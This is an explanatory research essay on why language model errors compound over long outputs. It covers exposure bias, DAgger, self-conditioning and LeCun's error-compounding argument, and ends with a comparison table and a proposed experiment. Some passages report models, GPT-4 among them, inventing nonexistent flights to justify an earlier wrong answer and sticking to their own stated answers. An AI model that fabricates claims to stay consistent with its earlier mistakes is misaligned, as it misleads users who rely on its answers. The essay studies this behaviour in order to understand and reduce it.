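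The square comes from the case where a program never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. With ε = 0.001, such a program makes on average about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The growth is only of order T if the program has a low error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and if an expert who took over after a mistake could soon put things right. If each mistake adds at most u to the loss when an expert takes over afterward, the total extra loss is at most uTε. Ross and colleagues achieve this with a method called DAgger. The program acts, an expert marks the right action for each situation it reached, and the program trains on these answers along with the old ones.

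*Scheduled sampling*, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, attempts the same thing with less work. During training, it sometimes replaces the true previous word with the model's own guess, and does so more often as training goes on. But no expert says what should follow the guess. If the original text reads "No, because the cities are in separate groups" and the model guesses "Yes", its target is still "because the cities are in separate groups", so it learns to ignore the wrong word but not to correct it.

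Later theory shows that errors need not grow with the square of the output's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the quadratic growth disappears if the model can represent the expert exactly, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors can grow with length again when the model cannot represent its target. A model is in that position if it can't finish a search before its first word but imitates a writer who has finished it. The flight questions may therefore meet the conditions for both exposure bias and self-delusion.

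Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured how error grows in text from a small GPT-2 model. They gave it 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles and compared its probabilities with those of an expert, a version of GPT-2 trained on such articles. The gap between the two at each step was that step's error. The total error grew almost quadratically with length. With greedy decoding, it was about 61% above the minimum, which is what the model would have accumulated if its own text had caused no extra error. That is far below the worst case, which over hundreds of tokens would be hundreds of times the minimum.

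Their measure also has little to do with whether the text is true. Raising the temperature to 1.2 reduced the excess to 25%, and they describe the resulting text as the most coherent, but in their example General Grant is arrested at the "Battle of Camp Amish". Greedy decoding mainly caused repetition in their experiments, whereas switching from it to a temperature of 0.9 barely changed how many of Zhang and colleagues' questions GPT-4 got wrong.

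If exposure bias causes snowballing, training models on their own outputs should reduce it. The results for thinking models mostly fit this prediction. Wrong earlier totals did not affect the Qwen3 thinking models, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in thinking models. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still invented flights, even though OpenAI had trained them on human ratings of their own answers. Tsui also reduced the blind spot in Llama by training it on a few thousand examples of reasoning written by other models. Snowballing may depend on whether the training text contains corrections, rather than on whether the model wrote it.

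Thinking models, including Qwen3, scored lower when Cheng and colleagues put failed solutions in the prompt. Exposure bias could explain some of that drop, since failed solutions seldom appear in the user's message during reinforcement learning. But the new answers resembled the failed solutions, and an unfamiliar context alone doesn't explain why a model would repeat a particular mistake.

Even a successful fix would not show which explanation is right. Ortega and colleagues propose training much like DAgger to fix self-delusion. One difference they point out is that DAgger's advantage shrinks as a program learns to predict the expert perfectly, while self-delusion remains.

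### An error-filled context as a pattern

A language model predicts what usually comes next, which after a run of wrong answers may be another wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this causes self-conditioning. It would explain why larger models also showed the effect, since they are better at continuing whatever their context contains.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports tests of two models on multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so mistakes in earlier digits should not matter. Yet both models were better at the last digit when the earlier digits were correct. The paper similarly suggests that a model may register its output as wrong and then continue in the same way. The model may also just lose track of which digit is last.

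The running-sum experiment supports this explanation over self-delusion. If a model treated its own wrong total as correct, it would add the next number to that total, and Sinha and colleagues would score the turn as right. Self-delusion alone therefore predicts no loss of turn accuracy, but accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Serval's experiment had the opposite result. The model kept counting correctly from a planted wrong number, as self-delusion predicts. The results may differ because one wrong number does little to establish a pattern.

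When Nam and colleagues planted answers at random, most of the small models' new errors matched the planted option. The models were therefore continuing a pattern of giving that particular answer, not just becoming more careless.

Copying can't explain the LessWrong test of GPT-3.5, because every question was different. Wrong answers about apples and deserts led to wrong answers about other things, so models can also continue a pattern of being wrong. The effect seems to occur only with several errors, or obvious ones. When Zhao and colleagues made the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies false, the rest was as accurate as before. Cheng and colleagues found that scores fell further as the number of wrong drafts grew.

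Pattern continuation is a poor explanation for the flight answers, because when GPT-4 invented its first flight, the only mistake in its context was the word "Yes".

### A preference for the model's own words

People usually try not to contradict themselves within a text, so a model trained on their writing may learn to do the same, and Zhang and colleagues suspected something like this. If the model tends to agree with its own statements in particular, and not just to keep the text coherent, an answer should influence it more when the model appears to have written that answer.

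The best evidence that models prefer to be consistent with themselves comes from Gemma, because seeing an answer made it less likely to change its own only when the answer it saw seemed to be its own. The blind spot that Tsui measured also fits this explanation, but it may arise because the model is partway through a reply. However, in three of the small models that Nam and colleagues tested, a user's wrong answer did more harm on average than the assistant's, perhaps because deference to the user outweighed any preference for consistency.

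Such a preference also can't explain errors that don't make earlier ones look right, such as a wrong sum at turn 100 that follows a wrong sum at turn 40. And in the study by Cheng and colleagues, the drafts that misled the models usually came from other models.

### Do errors compound without limit?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that errors must ruin any long answer from a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

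P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This falls towards zero as n grows. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun said it was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery from errors. Self-conditioning violates the second assumption, but this doesn't improve the language model's prospects, because it only adds errors after the first. The third assumption matters most. If a model has a 0.01 probability of going off track at each step and a 0.05 probability of getting back on, it will be on track 83% of the time in the long run (0.05/(0.01 + 0.05)). Without recovery, its chance of staying on track for 500 steps is 0.7%. Miranda proposes fitting the versions with and without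 recovery to real data but gives no results.

Errors could also compound faster than in LeCun's formula. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a simple model adds a fixed fraction c of all earlier failure probabilities to a base rate q, which gives

failure probability at step t ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the formula gives 7.1% at step 100 and passes 100% at step 234, so it can't hold indefinitely. It has no term for recovery, and the paper does not fit it to data.

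Real models do recover from errors. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can reach a wrong answer while reasoning and then revise it. The counts by Chen and colleagues imply that 15% to 35% of solutions with a marked trap still ended in the right answer, though some of those traps may have been harmless steps. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without any recovery, that would require about one error per 10,000 numbers.

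The argument is also wrong about the cause of the errors. As Rohatgi and colleagues note, any probability distribution over texts can be broken down into next-token probabilities, so writing one token at a time does not by itself cause errors. Thinking models still write that way. LeCun's formula comes closest to describing a model that commits to an answer and never revises it, and in 2023, asking GPT-4 for the steps first prevented most of those errors.

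### Comparing the explanations

| Case | Self-delusion | Exposure bias | Pattern continuation | Preference for own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 invents a flight after "Yes" | Fits if an unfinished search counts as hidden | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Wrong totals lead to new adding mistakes | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Qwen3 thinking models resist wrong totals | Fits | Fits | Fits only if training weakened the tendency | No clear prediction |
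| A model counts on correctly from a wrong number | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Gemma sticks to its own answer but not another model's | Fits in part | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fits |
| Small models repeat a randomly planted answer | Fits in part | Does not fit | Fits | Fits in part |
| Another model's failed solution shapes the new one | Does not apply | Fits in part | Fits | Does not fit |
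| A false opening leaves a biography as accurate as before | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

No single explanation fits every case. Pattern continuation best explains self-conditioning, where the new errors don't support the old ones. For snowballed claims, the other three explanations are still possible.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask a model about flights, using real routes in half the questions, and start each reply with a randomly chosen "Yes" or "No". The word would always be in the same place, but the prompt would attribute it to the model itself, to a person who had studied the map, or to a coin toss. A classifier like Yang and Jia's would estimate, before and after the word, whether the model treated the route as real. The researchers would then count the invented flights.

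If self-delusion is the cause, a "Yes" from the model or the person should raise the classifier's estimate, and the model should invent more flights where the estimate rises most. A "Yes" chosen by coin toss should have little effect. If the cause is a preference for the model's own words, the model should invent more flights to defend its own "Yes" than anyone else's, even when the estimate stays the same. If the cause is exposure bias, the model should invent about as many flights in all three versions, and a copy trained on examples of corrections should invent fewer. The questions with real routes would show whether mentioning a coin makes the model more accurate or only makes it reject whatever word it is given.
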